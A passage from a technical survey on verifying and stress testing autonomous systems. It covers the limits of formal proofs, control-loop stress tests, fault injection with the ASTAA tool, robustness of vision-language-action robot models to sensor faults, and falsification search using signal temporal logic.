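Published experiments on whole control loops therefore use small networks. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) tested controllers for a simulated cart with three hidden layers of 50, 100 or 200 neurons each, the largest having 80,000 connections between its hidden layers. It also tested controllers for a simplified car with a single hidden layer of 250, 500 or 1,000 neurons. Both algorithms handled the medium-sized car controller better than the smallest or the largest, so size alone did not determine the difficulty. *The FABRIC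 Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also tested half-size and double-size versions of the standard controllers, and included a simplified aircraft with six state variables for its orientation and rotation.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) found that on its standard benchmarks, which used small controllers, most of the excess width came from the vehicle's equations of motion. In a car controller with 500 neurons, only 7 were unstable in an initial pass, and splitting them did not help. Separate experiments with image-based systems took 120 hours on a powerful graphics processor. That is practical for a researcher, but an engineering team that changes its software every night may not be able to repeat it each time.

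Formal verification needs a model of the environment, and a faster verifier would not supply a missing one. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) note in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* that nobody can fully specify the "open world" around these systems in formal terms. Farrell and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable and has to cope with ocean currents, sonar images, infrequent data and no satellite positioning. Its designers only partly know the dynamics of its surroundings.

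Broader assumptions do not solve this. Suppose engineers allow the pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 10 metres per second. Someone 4 metres from the centre of the lane could then reach it in 0.4 seconds, while the car travels less than 5 metres. No car could pass a person on the pavement at normal speed and satisfy the property. If the engineers instead limit people to walking pace, the proof succeeds but does not cover anyone who runs. Kochenderfer et al. (2018) argue that driving failures cannot be completely eliminated, so safety validation should also identify the most likely ones. Identifying them requires probabilities, which a proof about all allowed behaviours does not contain.

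Systems that rely on cameras are also hard to verify formally. Engineers can model a braking car fairly well with equations, but nobody has a formula for every image in which a pedestrian is visible. It is useful to prove that small changes to one photograph do not alter the classifier's answer, but the proof does not cover the same person in a raincoat on another street.

The specification may also be incomplete. The crossing controller's written requirement leaves out people on the pavement, so a proof that the controller meets it would not cover them. A test whose oracle checks only the written requirement has the same weakness. An oracle that checks for contact between car and pedestrian, regardless of that requirement, can expose the omission.

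*Testing "it" in an open world assumption* (Fainekos, 2023) argues for using formal requirements in testing as well as in verification. Its examples include formulas that a program can evaluate over time, such as one requiring the engine speed to stay above 1,100 revolutions per minute whenever the engine idles. Engineers can use such a formula both as a proof goal and as an oracle for a stress test. The formula makes clear what counts as a failure, but someone still has to think of the requirement.

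Stress testing shares some of these limits. A simulation also needs a model of the environment, which may leave out the same things as the proof. The US Department of Defense (DoD) warns in its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) that black-box software and AI components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. With real hardware, however, testers can discover effects that nobody modeled, such as a gripper slipping on a dusty surface.

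### What formal methods offer in return

Dutertre, Rushby and colleagues (2008), in *Formal Verification and Automated Testing for Diagnostic and Monitoring Systems*, emphasise that proofs examine all circumstances within a given scope, whereas tests and simulations only sample them. This holds even for huge numbers of fault combinations, and for systems that also involve timing and continuous motion. The methods are symbolic, so they can use one formula to represent a whole set of cases instead of listing each one.

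If an aircraft has 30 components that can each either work or fail, there are about 1.07 billion combinations. Simulating them all at one second each would take 34 years. A search might find a dangerous combination much sooner, but if it found none, the engineers would not know whether one existed. A proof covering all the combinations would establish whether one exists for the modelled faults.

Proofs are most practical for components with clear boundaries, such as the logic that switches between modes or decides when a drone must return home. Farrell and colleagues note that symbolic approaches, in which software reasons with explicit rules, are often more transparent and easier to verify than machine learning, which usually scales better to large problems. A designer can combine the two by letting a learned component propose a manoeuvre and a small, verified component veto it. But the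 veto depends on the measurements that reach it, so a verified rule about pedestrians won't be applied if the camera misses the pedestrian.

Engineers can also check assumptions while the system operates by using a runtime monitor, a program that raises an alarm when a stated condition fails. For the braking proof, the monitor could compare the car's measured deceleration with the assumed 6 metres per second squared and slow the car if the road is slippery. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse in which a monitor checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker.

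Another of their case studies combined several methods. A spacecraft with a camera, an arm and a gripper had to find a suitable grasping point on a piece of space debris, grasp it and pull it in without a collision. The researchers wrote 20 requirements for the existing system, including requirements for the choice of grasping point, collision avoidance and the force applied. They used Dafny, a tool that proves properties of programs, and monitors that ran with the system, both in simulation and on a physical testbed. The monitors could detect faults that the researchers injected. Tests on the hardware also showed that physical limitations affected some requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation.

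Fault injection is a form of stress testing, and here it produced evidence about the monitors that the proofs depend on. A monitor must detect the problem early enough, and the system needs a safe response. For a car, slowing down may be enough. In another case study, a drone inspecting an underground mine has no satellite navigation and may lose its radio signal. Its planned response is to retrace its path and land, but it can collide with the mine on the way back, so the response needs testing too. Developers also cannot write monitors for assumptions they do not know they are making.

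*A stress testing framework for autonomous system verification and validation (v&v)* (Falco and Gilpin, 2021), presented at the IEEE International Conference on Autonomous Systems, proposes a framework that uses stress tests for both purposes. Testers can check whether the finished software meets a requirement that engineers have proved only for a model (verification), and look for harm that the requirements do not cover (validation).

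Teams can also apply proofs and tests to the same task. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot that hands table legs to a person during assembly. The robot should let go only when the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are all correct. The researchers used formal verification and simulation-based testing, among other techniques, so that the results could corroborate each other. If a proof and a test give conflicting results, at least one of the model, the simulator and the requirement must be wrong, and the engineers have a concrete case to investigate.

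### Breaking the assumptions behind a controller

Control engineering has long relied on proofs with simplifying assumptions, so it is a good example of what stress tests add. A control loop steers a physical quantity towards a desired value, called the reference. For a drone, the reference may be an altitude of 1 metre. The controller's guarantees depend on a linear model of the drone's motion, which is accurate only near an expected operating point, such as level flight.

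*Stress Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues, lists six assumptions behind such designs:

- Different control loops do not interfere with each other.
- Switches between modes do not affect the controller.
- The original, non-linear model is accurate enough.
- The system stays close enough to its operating point for the linear model to be valid.
- Rounding of numbers does no significant harm.
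- Running the controller in separate time steps, instead of continuously, does no significant harm.

The study tests whether the linear model remains valid. Methods for testing rounding and timing already exist, and errors in the original physical model depend too much on the particular machine for a general method to test them. The study leaves interference and mode switches for later, because a control loop that performs poorly alone is unlikely to do better when other loops disturb it.

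Saturation is a common way to leave the linear range. It occurs when a motor reaches its maximum force, so a larger command has no effect. A drone can still fly well when this happens. Control theory has measures of how much deviation a controller can tolerate, but engineers calculate them from linear models too, so they have to find the practical limit by testing.

The researchers call the situations in which the controller still behaves as designed its design scope. This includes cases where an assumption fails without affecting the behaviour. They illustrate it with a simple altitude simulation in which the motors can supply at most 2 newtons in either direction. The reference jumps back and forth between two heights:

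| Size of jump | Time for one cycle | Do the motors saturate? | Behaviour of the drone | Degree of non-linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 10 s | No | Follows the reference | 0.05 |
| 0.6 m | 1 s | No | Too slow to follow | 0.06 |
| 1.5 m | 10 s | Briefly | Follows the reference | 0.01 |
| 3.5 m | 5 s | For long periods | Rises to 4.5 m when told to reach 3.5 m | 0.16 |

The drone that cannot keep up with the one-second cycle is still within its design scope, because the linear model correctly predicts this behaviour. Every control loop has a bandwidth, roughly the fastest change it can follow, and it smooths out faster changes. The drone that overshoots by a metre is outside its design scope because the linear model no longer predicts its movement.

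To measure the difference, the researchers break signals down into sine waves of different frequencies. A linear system can make a sine wave larger, smaller or later, but it cannot turn it into a wave of another frequency. New frequencies in the output are therefore a sign of non-linear behaviour. The degree of non-linearity in the table is

(largest new frequency component in the output) / (largest frequency component in the reference).

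A value of 0.15 means the strongest new component is 15% as large as the strongest in the reference. The researchers used this as their threshold because they saw unexpected behaviour at deviations of about that size. Very low values are mostly numerical noise, so the 0.01 for the 1.5-metre jump does not mean this run was better than the gentler ones. Each test has to repeat its pattern several times because a longer recording separates frequencies more finely. The drone needed five repetitions, the motor seven and the aircraft ten.

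### Generating the tests

The researchers describe every test with one formula:

r(t) = α φ(γt).

Here r(t) is the reference at time t, and φ is a repeating shape with a height of one and a cycle of one second. α scales the shape's height and γ scales its speed. For a square wave, α = 3.5 and γ = 0.2 produce jumps of 3.5 metres with a cycle of five seconds, as in the last row of the table. This lets testers change the size and speed of a manoeuvre separately without changing its shape.

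They can then plot each test by frequency and amplitude. In the simplest picture, small, slow references are in a safe region near the origin. Larger or faster ones lead to saturation, and still larger ones take the system out of its design scope. The real boundaries are not known in advance and depend on the shape of the reference. A square wave contains many frequencies, so it may cause trouble at an amplitude and frequency where a sine wave does not.

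The procedure starts with ranges that the engineers supply, such as the largest altitude change they expect. At each frequency, it uses sine waves to estimate the largest reference amplitude the system can handle. If a sine wave takes the system past the threshold, the procedure next tries an amplitude halfway to a smaller one. Otherwise, it tries an amplitude halfway to a larger one. The result is an optimistic upper limit, because the other wave shapes are more demanding. The procedure then generates square, sawtooth, triangular and trapezoidal waves below this limit, with more near the top, where problems are more likely to begin.

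No single run reveals the true boundary, so the researchers also compare runs. They expect larger or faster references to increase the degree of non-linearity, and faster ones to be harder to follow. They also expect all four shapes to give the same bandwidth. A pair of tests that breaks one of these expectations is worth investigating. Software engineers call such expectations metamorphic relations, which are useful when nobody knows in advance exactly what a test should output.

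### What the drone, motor and aircraft tests found

The researchers applied the method to simulations of a tiny drone, an electric motor and a light aircraft. The drone, called the Crazyflie, is about 6 centimetres across and has open-source software. The motor turns to a desired angle, as a motor in a robot's joint might. The aircraft controls its altitude with the elevator, a moving surface on the tail. The researchers simulated the motor in five configurations, all with saturation, limited sensor precision and a common technique for turning digital commands into voltage. Four also had one extra non-linear effect each: constant friction, friction that grows with the square of speed, a dead zone in which small commands do nothing, or play between gear teeth.

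| System | Frequencies tested | Largest change in reference | Tests | Measured bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.1–2 Hz | 6 m | 1,124 | About 0.6 Hz |
| Motor, five configurations | 0.005–3 Hz | One full turn | 25,470 | Just under 1 Hz; below 0.5 Hz with quadratic friction |
| Light aircraft | 0.005–0.5 Hz | 750 m | 3,593 | About 0.15 Hz |

On a 2017 laptop, the 30,187 tests took a few hours for the drone, a few hours for the aircraft, and almost a day for each motor configuration. The researchers say that far fewer tests would have found the same regions.

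On every system, the tests ranged from no saturation to saturation for about 90% or more of the run, so they covered the transition where the guarantee begins to fail. Constant friction, the dead zone and gear play occurred in almost every run but did not push the motor out of its design scope. An engineer who knew only that these effects existed could easily have spent time on the wrong ones.

Larger and faster references were not always worse. Above 1 hertz, the drone's motors were saturated almost all the time, yet many runs showed little non-linear behaviour because the drone barely responded to such rapid changes, which left saturation little chance to distort its movement. By contrast, some large, slow references made the motor turn beyond the range of its sensor, and the controller could not bring it back for the rest of the test. Testers who tried only the largest and fastest references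 would have missed this failure.

Comparing the runs also revealed failures that the degree of non-linearity did not detect. In some sawtooth tests, the drone hit the ground, which stopped its movement without adding new frequencies. The degree of non-linearity therefore stayed low, but the bandwidth calculated from these runs was too small. In some trapezoidal tests, the aircraft deviated unexpectedly when the reference changed from a steady climb to level flight. The researchers had not built the aircraft model and could not identify the cause, so they recommend that the model's developers investigate.

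These results come from simulations, although two of the models are fairly closely linked to real machines. In earlier work, the researchers had found that the drone model flew similarly to the real drone, and the motor model runs the same control code as the physical motor. They inspected the plots by eye and tested one control loop at a time. Tests of the altitude loop alone, for example, cannot show what happens when a drone tilts to move sideways and loses some of its lift.

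Stress testing finds where the control guarantee stops being reliable. Engineers need a separate safety property to decide which runs are dangerous, because a drone that stays within its design scope can still fly into a wall if the planning software sends it there.

Engineers can use the boundary of the design scope to decide what to change. If a delivery drone must make manoeuvres outside it, they can fit stronger motors or redesign the controller. If a system does not need such manoeuvres, they can add a runtime check that rejects or smooths any reference likely to cause trouble, such as a sudden large change of altitude for the light aircraft. The check helps to keep the system where the linear model is valid, so the original proof covers normal operation more reliably. Because the check relies on the boundary the tests found, engineers have to repeat the tests after a change to the motors,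 sensors or control software.

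## What happens when the system receives faulty or misleading inputs?

The control-loop tests used difficult but valid commands. A system in service may also receive wrong values because a cable comes loose, a program divides by zero, or a camera keeps sending the same picture. Fault injection means introducing such errors on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds. Robustness testing is one form of fault injection.

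The robotics centre NREC developed a tool called ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures) to test how systems respond to faulty inputs. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes five years of using it on 17 robots, vehicles and software libraries, including humanoid robots, industrial arms and a planning system for an unmanned naval vessel.

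### How ASTAA tests a robot

Members of the team had earlier built Ballista, which tested operating systems by calling their functions with values from a dictionary. The dictionary held ordinary and exceptional values, such as an empty memory address, the largest possible integer, and NaN, the marker for a result that is "not a number". Across 30 systems, the engineers found 57 functions where a single bad call could crash the whole operating system.

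Isolated calls reveal less about a robot. Its path planner may do nothing until it has a map, a position and a goal, and its controllers need new readings many times a second. The robot's components usually exchange messages over an internal network, so ASTAA intercepts the messages there. It changes selected fields and lets everything else through, which keeps the robot running normally up to the moment of the fault. Each change follows one pattern:

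For all messages of type A on channel X between times t₁ and t₂, set field f to value v.

The message types, channels and fields come from the system's documentation. ASTAA picks the times at random and takes the value from a dictionary for that type of data. NREC points out that it works through external interfaces, so testers do not need the source code. Testers usually leave timestamps, sequence numbers and version numbers alone, because a receiver tends to reject a message with an invalid one before the test reaches the deeper code.

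Some components, such as a program that converts coordinates, do not influence their own later inputs. Testers can replay a recorded log to these components with one field changed, and the messages still arrive in a valid order. Testing subsystems separately revealed more than half of the bugs. Replay is less suitable for a complete control loop. If a false reading makes a car brake, the positions in the log continue as if it had not braked, so testers need a live system or a simulator that responds to the car's actions.

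During each run, monitors check for crashes, processes that stop responding, and violations of safety invariants. An invariant is a condition that must hold throughout the run, such as "the robot stays below its speed limit".

After a failure, ASTAA tries to narrow the log to the messages that caused it. It removes groups of messages and replays the rest. If the failure still occurs, the removed messages were not needed to cause it. If a single message out of 1,000 caused the failure, about ten halvings are enough to find it. A second procedure identifies which fields in the remaining messages are needed to reproduce the failure and what values they must have. Some systems cannot replay a log, so their developers have to diagnose the failure from the full record.

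### A speed that is not a number

Hutchison and colleagues tested a robot that compared its current speed with a limit. When the current speed was NaN (not a number), the comparison never showed the robot to be too fast, and the robot sped up indefinitely.

In a simplified example, a vehicle's limiter sets the throttle to zero if the speed is greater than 5 metres per second and otherwise passes on the requested throttle. The program that reads the wheel sensor calculates speed by dividing the distance travelled by the time elapsed. If two identical readings arrive with the same timestamp, it divides zero by zero and returns NaN ("not a number"). Testing whether NaN is greater than 5 gives "false", so the limiter passes on the requested throttle however fast the vehicle is moving.

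| Step | Valid reading | Faulty reading |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in the message | 6 m/s | NaN |
| Is the speed greater than 5? | True | False |
| Throttle command, if the driver requests 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Vehicle | Slows down | Keeps accelerating |

The limiter would be safer if it passed the throttle command through only when the speed was 5 or less, because NaN would also fail that comparison and the throttle would close. Better still, the limiter would reject the reading and report the fault.

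One bad reading can have a lasting effect. Suppose a vehicle smooths its speed readings by adding 90% of the previous average to 10% of the new reading. Any sum that includes NaN ("not a number") is itself NaN, so a single NaN reading makes every later average NaN and disables the vehicle's speed limiter until someone restarts the software.

No program crashes in this example, so a test that checks only for program crashes would pass. A monitor could also miss the failure if it read the same speed message and checked whether the value was greater than 5. The monitor needs an independent measurement of the vehicle's speed, such as the simulator's own record.

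Speed limits also fail for more ordinary reasons. One vehicle exceeded its limit in reverse because the software compared a negative speed with a positive limit. In the drone software ArduPilot, testers found that a drone could exceed its speed limit even when its speed in each of two directions was within the limit. For example, a drone moving at 4 metres per second both north and east travels at about 5.7 metres per second. The ArduPilot error occurred in normal operation, without any injected fault.

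### What the tests found

Hutchison and colleagues analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 of their projects. One wrong value in a single field was enough to trigger about 42% of them, and another 22% required wrong values in several fields of the same message. About 5% appeared without any change to the messages, typically because of configuration errors.

However, a faulty input often triggered a bug only when the right messages came before or after it. Of the 133 bugs that the researchers could classify in this way, 74 appeared only after the system had received suitable start-up messages, or only if normal messages continued after the fault. A tester who sent the same bad value to an idle component would have missed these bugs.

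Many defects came from assumptions about data, such as that an image's stated size matches its height and width. In one system, a large angle caused an endless loop. Programs often bring an angle into the normal range by subtracting a full turn, about 6.28 radians, until the result is small enough. But near 10¹⁷, standard 64-bit floating-point numbers are 16 apart, so each subtraction rounds back to the original angle.

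About 69% of the bugs showed up as crashes or hangs. That figure partly reflects what the testers could check, because many of the systems had no written safety specification. In one system with a specification, 64% of the bugs violated it without causing a crash or hang.

*The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, 2021) examines nine systems that the team had tested with invariants. It refers to the confidential systems by letter.

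| System | Bugs found | Bugs that only invariant checks revealed |
|---|---|---|
| A, unmanned ground vehicle | 27 | 22 |
| ArduPilot, drone software | 16 | 2 |
| Fetch, warehouse robot | 12 | 4 |
| C, software layer for robots | 8 | 4 |
| Turtlebot, small rover | 5 | 2 |
| E, robot that assists people | 3 | 1 |
| B, search-and-rescue robot | 2 | 1 |
| D, software layer for robots | 1 | 1 |
| Niryo One, robot arm | 1 | 1 |
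| Total | 75 | 38 |

Judging by the total, crash detection alone would miss half the bugs, but system A accounts for most of those. Without system A, the share falls to one third (16 of 48). Only system A's developers supplied a concrete safety specification, so testers might well have found more violations in the other systems with better specifications. The paper's text gives different counts for systems B and C, but they hardly change the overall result.

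The violations included excessive speeds, late messages and joints bent beyond their limits. On the Niryo One, an invalid joystick input made the simulated arm hit the robot's own body.

Neither study compared ASTAA with other test methods on the same systems, so the figures do not show how many of these bugs ordinary testing would have found. The figures also cover only bugs that ASTAA could find, and a method that changes one field at a time will naturally find many bugs that need only one change.

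### Monitors as partial test oracles

A monitor is a partial test oracle because it detects only the failures that someone has specified. For example, a speed monitor may raise no alarm when a vehicle drives into a ditch at 3 metres per second, if that speed is within its limit.

Checking a system against invariants can also raise false alarms, often because an invariant is badly worded. For example, any moving robot briefly violates the rule "The robot must not move while the emergency stop is engaged" after someone presses the button. Zizyte and colleagues instead require the robot to stop completely within two seconds, which a program can check fairly.

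Where no specification exists, testers have to guess. For late messages, the same team suggests an alarm when the gap between messages is three times the longest gap in normal operation. If messages normally arrive at most 0.1 seconds apart, the alarm sounds after 0.3 seconds, by which time the car at the crossing has travelled 3.5 metres. A tighter threshold would detect trouble sooner but produce more false alarms. Such guesses can still be useful. In system A, diagnosing timing alarms led the team to potential infinite loops.

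A false alarm wastes some of an engineer's time during testing, but in service it may cause needless braking. Even a low error rate can produce frequent false alarms. For example, a monitor that checks a condition ten times a second and is wrong once in 100,000 checks raises a false alarm about every 2.8 hours.

Testers can also compare a run that has a fault to the same run without it. In *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, Hickey and Vlahopoulos did this for a simulated military convoy in which one vehicle follows another. They scored path deviation, excessive speed, jerky movement and similar effects, which let them distinguish a clean mission from one that the vehicle barely completed.

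A search program combined and varied errors in the vehicle's satellite positioning. Offsets as small as 1.1 metres, together with a drift of 0.1 metres per second, caused failures. After 30 seconds, such an error amounts to 4.1 metres, more than the width of many traffic lanes. Each position the vehicle received was plausible, so a check for NaN or out-of-range values would not have detected the fault. To detect it, the software would have to compare the position with another source, such as the distance the vehicle's wheels had covered.

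### Strange scenes and monitors that explain themselves

An input can also mislead when every sensor is working. For example, a truck may be carrying traffic lights. The camera image is accurate, and the software may correctly label the objects as traffic lights, but a car that treats them as signals for its own lane may brake on an open road.

In *Accountability Layers*, Gilpin proposes generating images of misleading scenes and presenting them to a car whose components have monitors that produce explanations. Her suggestions include shadows before tunnels, fallen signs and trucks carrying traffic lights. In the truck example, she wants the system to reason that the lights are not signals to obey because they are unlit and move at the same speed as the truck.

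The doctoral thesis *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) describes monitors that check the outputs of a system's components. Each output is converted into a simple description, and a monitor judges whether that description is reasonable and gives reasons. Another program, the synthesizer, resolves conflicts using a list of priorities that ranks passenger safety above comfort and efficiency.

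Gilpin's main example is based on the 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The vision monitor flags the object labels as inconsistent and recommends discounting them. The lidar monitor reports a large moving object and recommends avoiding it, while the planning component recommends driving on. The synthesizer concludes that the car should swerve and slow down, because it is travelling too fast to stop suddenly.

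The rules behind these explanations also have gaps. One rule classes an object as a threat if it is moving, nearby and large. Taken literally, the rule would not class a stationary lorry blocking the lane as a threat.

Gilpin evaluated the monitoring system on a simulation of the Uber accident and on existing driving data with wrong labels inserted. *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) also reports tests on driving scenarios and data. In the thesis, users rated 40 explanations of vehicle plans and scene descriptions, but a person may find an explanation convincing even when it is wrong. The presentation described combining generated scenes with explaining monitors as still "ongoing work" and included no measurement of how often the monitors would recognise a truck carrying traffic lights.

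*A Framework for Generating Dangerous Scenes for Testing Robustness*, by Xu, Mi and Gilpin, developed part of the image generation further, with a program that changes the positions of vehicles in existing driving images. They produced five kinds of dangerous scene from computer-generated versions of a well-known driving dataset. Xu's later thesis, *A Framework for Generating Dangerous Scenes*, compared explanations of a neural network's behaviour on original and altered data. These are steps towards the proposed test, but they do not show that an explaining monitor would prevent an accident.

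Generated images can make the test oracle wrong, because the generator may change the correct answer along with the picture. For example, a generator adding rain to a photograph of a two-lane road might accidentally add a third lane. A car that reports three lanes would then be right, but the test would record a failure because the original label is still two.

*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) describes a way to limit this. The method starts from a real image, alters it only partially and requires the generator to keep the original road layout. It also steers the changes towards a chosen type, such as a different environment, because an unrestricted search can drift towards warped buildings or skies. Many other groups now use generative models in testing. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025),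 a survey, covers programs that generate collisions of a chosen type and programs that search for text prompts leading to hazardous but varied scenes.

### Faults in learned robot controllers

Invalid values expose missing checks in hand-written code, but a neural network that turns images into actions has few explicit checks. Koopman and Wagner note that such a network's training data serve as its requirements in practice. They warn that the network may respond differently to a situation that people consider almost the same as one it was trained on.

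A system can score well on a benchmark and still fail when its inputs are faulty. The test program in *ANTI-CARLA* (2022) used bad weather and blocked cameras to find failures in driving software that had scored 100% on a standard simulated benchmark.

Recent work has concentrated on vision-language-action models, neural networks that receive camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the camera position, lighting, sensor noise and other conditions in simulated tabletop tasks. Modest changes reduced the success rate from 95% to below 30%. Changing the instruction had little effect, but this was not evidence of robustness, because further experiments showed that the models tended to ignore instructions altogether.

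*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks fixed and changed only the robot's hardware and set-up. It applied 11 kinds of fault at five levels, from everyday drift to a markedly different installation. Average success across eight models fell from 93.2% without faults to 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. Moving the main camera reduced success the most.

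Random errors in the arm position reported to the models had almost no effect, probably because the models could see the arm. But when Cui and colleagues fed similar errors of 2 centimetres into the low-level controller of one model's arm, success fell from 96% to 47%. A tester who injected errors in only one of these places would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

The position report also matters more when a camera fails. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, each trained with and without the position report. With normal images, both versions of one model, π0.5, succeeded in about 95% of attempts at one set of tasks. When the camera on the robot's wrist went black at the start, the version with the position report succeeded in 21.3% of attempts and the other in none. Testing one fault at a time can therefore make a backup input look useless,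 because its benefit may appear only when another input fails.

Suh and colleagues also compared a black image with a frozen one. The results for π0.5 with the position report and a faulty wrist camera, over 150 attempts each, were as follows:

| Outcome | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 21.3% | 0% |
| Another object moved by more than 2 cm | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Sustained contact force above 100 newtons | 0% | 36.0% |

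The frozen image is the more dangerous fault here, although it looks normal. In the first second, the robot's movements closely matched those it made with a working camera, but by 2.5 to 4 seconds, the directions of the two sets of movements were almost unrelated. A monitor that detects repeated frames within a second might therefore stop the arm before it does much harm.

A black image caused more trouble once the robot was holding something. After the wrist camera went black, π0.5 dropped the object in 4% of attempts with the position report and 28.7% without it.

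A small trial on a real robot partly matched the simulation results. With normal images, π0.5 put a block in a bowl in all ten attempts. It succeeded nine times with the main camera black, five times with that camera frozen and never with a faulty wrist camera. In two of the nine successes, the robot touched something it should not have, a safety problem that the success rate alone would have hidden. In simulation, frozen images tended to push joints towards their limits, but this did not happen consistently on the real robot.

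Repairing a faulty input can have side effects. Suh and colleagues found that replacing the signal from a black main camera with an average signal from training raised π0.5's success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of attempts in which it disturbed other objects also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%. They suggest that the model moves less when an image is black and may treat the replacement as a real view. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) describes another approach, a separate module that tries to restore damaged images before the model receives them. Suh and colleagues' results are a reason to measure contact and drops, as well as task success, after such a repair.

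Faults can also arise after the model has chosen its action. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) considers joints that lock, lose part of their range or develop more friction, so that a correct command produces the wrong movement. The real-robot tests in *RobustVLA* (2025) disturbed motor calibration and interfered with communications. They left out the external forces used in simulation because these could have damaged the robot.

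### Would these inputs ever occur?

Testers argue that a value can expose a missing check or a weakness in the design even if no real sensor would send it, and that other faults could trigger the same weakness. They give this answer to developers who object that the input in a bug report from such a test is unrealistic.

Input checks could have prevented most of the bugs that Hutchison and colleagues analysed. Checks on single values could have prevented 58 bugs, and checks that related values agree could have prevented 40. Neither kind of check would have prevented another 14. Many of the checks need only a few lines of code, so adding one may be quicker than debating whether it is needed.

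Inputs dismissed as implausible can also cause damage. ASTAA found that one robot's software could accept an unlimited negative angle for its arm, which would let the arm hit the robot's base. The developers dismissed the input as implausible, but a few weeks later they triggered the bug by accident, and the arm seriously damaged an expensive tool at its end. Zizyte and colleagues describe a very similar accident with system E. It is probably the same accident, so the two papers should not count as separate confirmation.

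A costlier example is the European lander Schiaparelli. In 2016 its software calculated that it had reached the ground when it was still several kilometres above Mars. Hutchison and colleagues put the loss at $350 million and say the software probably did not allow for timing inconsistencies between sensors.

These cases show that such inputs can occur, but neither ASTAA study measured how often they do. Hutchison and colleagues argue that most of the bugs they found are close to normal operation because triggering them takes so few changes to the messages, but this is weak evidence about frequency. An infinite speed is only one change away from a normal message, yet the sensor software may be unable to produce it. Engineers can investigate a particular bug by checking whether the upstream software can produce the input that triggers it. In the NaN example, two readings with the same timestamp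 can cause the fault unless the wheel-sensor program rejects them. A later update could remove that protection, which is a reason to keep a check in the limiter as well.

Results from Cui and colleagues support the claim about design weaknesses. They rotated the direction in which the robot arm carried out its commands, an error that a badly calibrated camera might cause. Averaged over five levels of severity, the model OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 96.6% to 67.3%, while another model, X-VLA, fell only from 97.6% to 96.8%. X-VLA outputs target positions instead of small relative movements, which may let it repeatedly correct the remaining error. All the images and commands were valid, so no input check would have revealed this difference.

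The objection is stronger against extreme faults and generated scenes. At the highest level in the tests by Cui and colleagues, the main camera was twisted by 25 degrees, which a technician would probably notice. Testers can partly address the objection by starting with small faults and reporting the smallest one that causes a failure. A developer may reasonably ignore a position error of a thousand kilometres, but has much less reason to ignore one that starts at 1.1 metres and slowly grows.

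## How does a search find the situations in which a system fails?

Some failures occur only when several modest disturbances combine, so testers who inject one fault at a time will miss them. The simplest way to look for these failures is random simulation, also called direct Monte Carlo simulation. Testers draw every disturbance from the disturbance model, run the simulator, check whether the system failed, and repeat.

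Suppose a car takes three readings of a pedestrian's position on its way to a crossing. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and the car crashes if they add up to at least six standard deviations of a single reading's error. About one random run in 3,800 ends in a crash. If the threshold is nine standard deviations instead, about one run in 10 million does. At one second per run, the tester would wait almost four months on average for the first crash.

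Random simulation makes no use of near misses. A run with a total error of 5.9 standard deviations counts as a pass, just like a run with no error, and neither result affects the next run. A search algorithm uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next disturbances, so it needs a measure of how close each run came to failure.

### Measuring how close a run came

Engineers can derive this number from a formal statement of the safety property. Signal temporal logic is a language for stating properties of quantities that change over time. Corso and colleagues use it to write their separation rule for two aircraft, mentioned earlier, as

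□[0,∞] ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100).

Here d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical distances, in feet, between the aircraft. The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and □ means "at every moment of the interval written after it", which here is the whole flight.

The robustness value is the amount by which a run satisfies or violates such a formula. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with robustness testing.) The aircraft need only one of the two separations at any moment, so the calculation takes the larger of d_h − 500 and d_v − 100. A run is only as safe as its worst moment, so the robustness value ρ is the smallest of these results over time:

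ρ = min over t of max(d_h − 500, d_v − 100).

| Time | d_h | d_v | d_h − 500 | d_v − 100 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 3,000 ft | 80 ft | 2,500 | −20 | 2,500 |
| 20 s | 620 ft | 250 ft | 120 | 150 | 150 |
| 30 s | 400 ft | 130 ft | −100 | 30 | 30 |

If these were the only moments in the run, its robustness value would be 30, meaning that every distance could shrink by almost 30 feet and the run would still satisfy the rule. If the vertical distance at 30 seconds were 90 feet, the value would be −10 and the run would be a failure.

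Falsification then becomes a minimisation problem. The search looks for the disturbance sequence x whose run f(x) has the lowest robustness value, and it can stop as soon as the value falls below zero.

The value can be hard to minimise because it depends only on the worst moment, so a change at any other moment may have no effect on it. When a property combines quantities in different units, such as engine speed in revolutions per minute and altitude in kilometres, the larger numbers can also outweigh the smaller ones. Engineers can correct for this by dividing each quantity by its range, but they may not know the range beforehand. For simple collisions, researchers often use the miss distance instead, which is the smallest distance between the two vehicles.

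### What each kind of search needs from the simulator

The survey by Corso and colleagues compares several families of search algorithms, which differ in what they choose and how much access to the simulator they need.

| Method | What it chooses | What the simulator must provide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | A complete disturbance sequence | A score for each run | The space of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run |
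| Path planning | The next disturbance, starting from any state reached so far | The current state, and a way to reload it or replay the run exactly | Long runs can need enormous trees, and randomness outside the tester's control spoils the replay |
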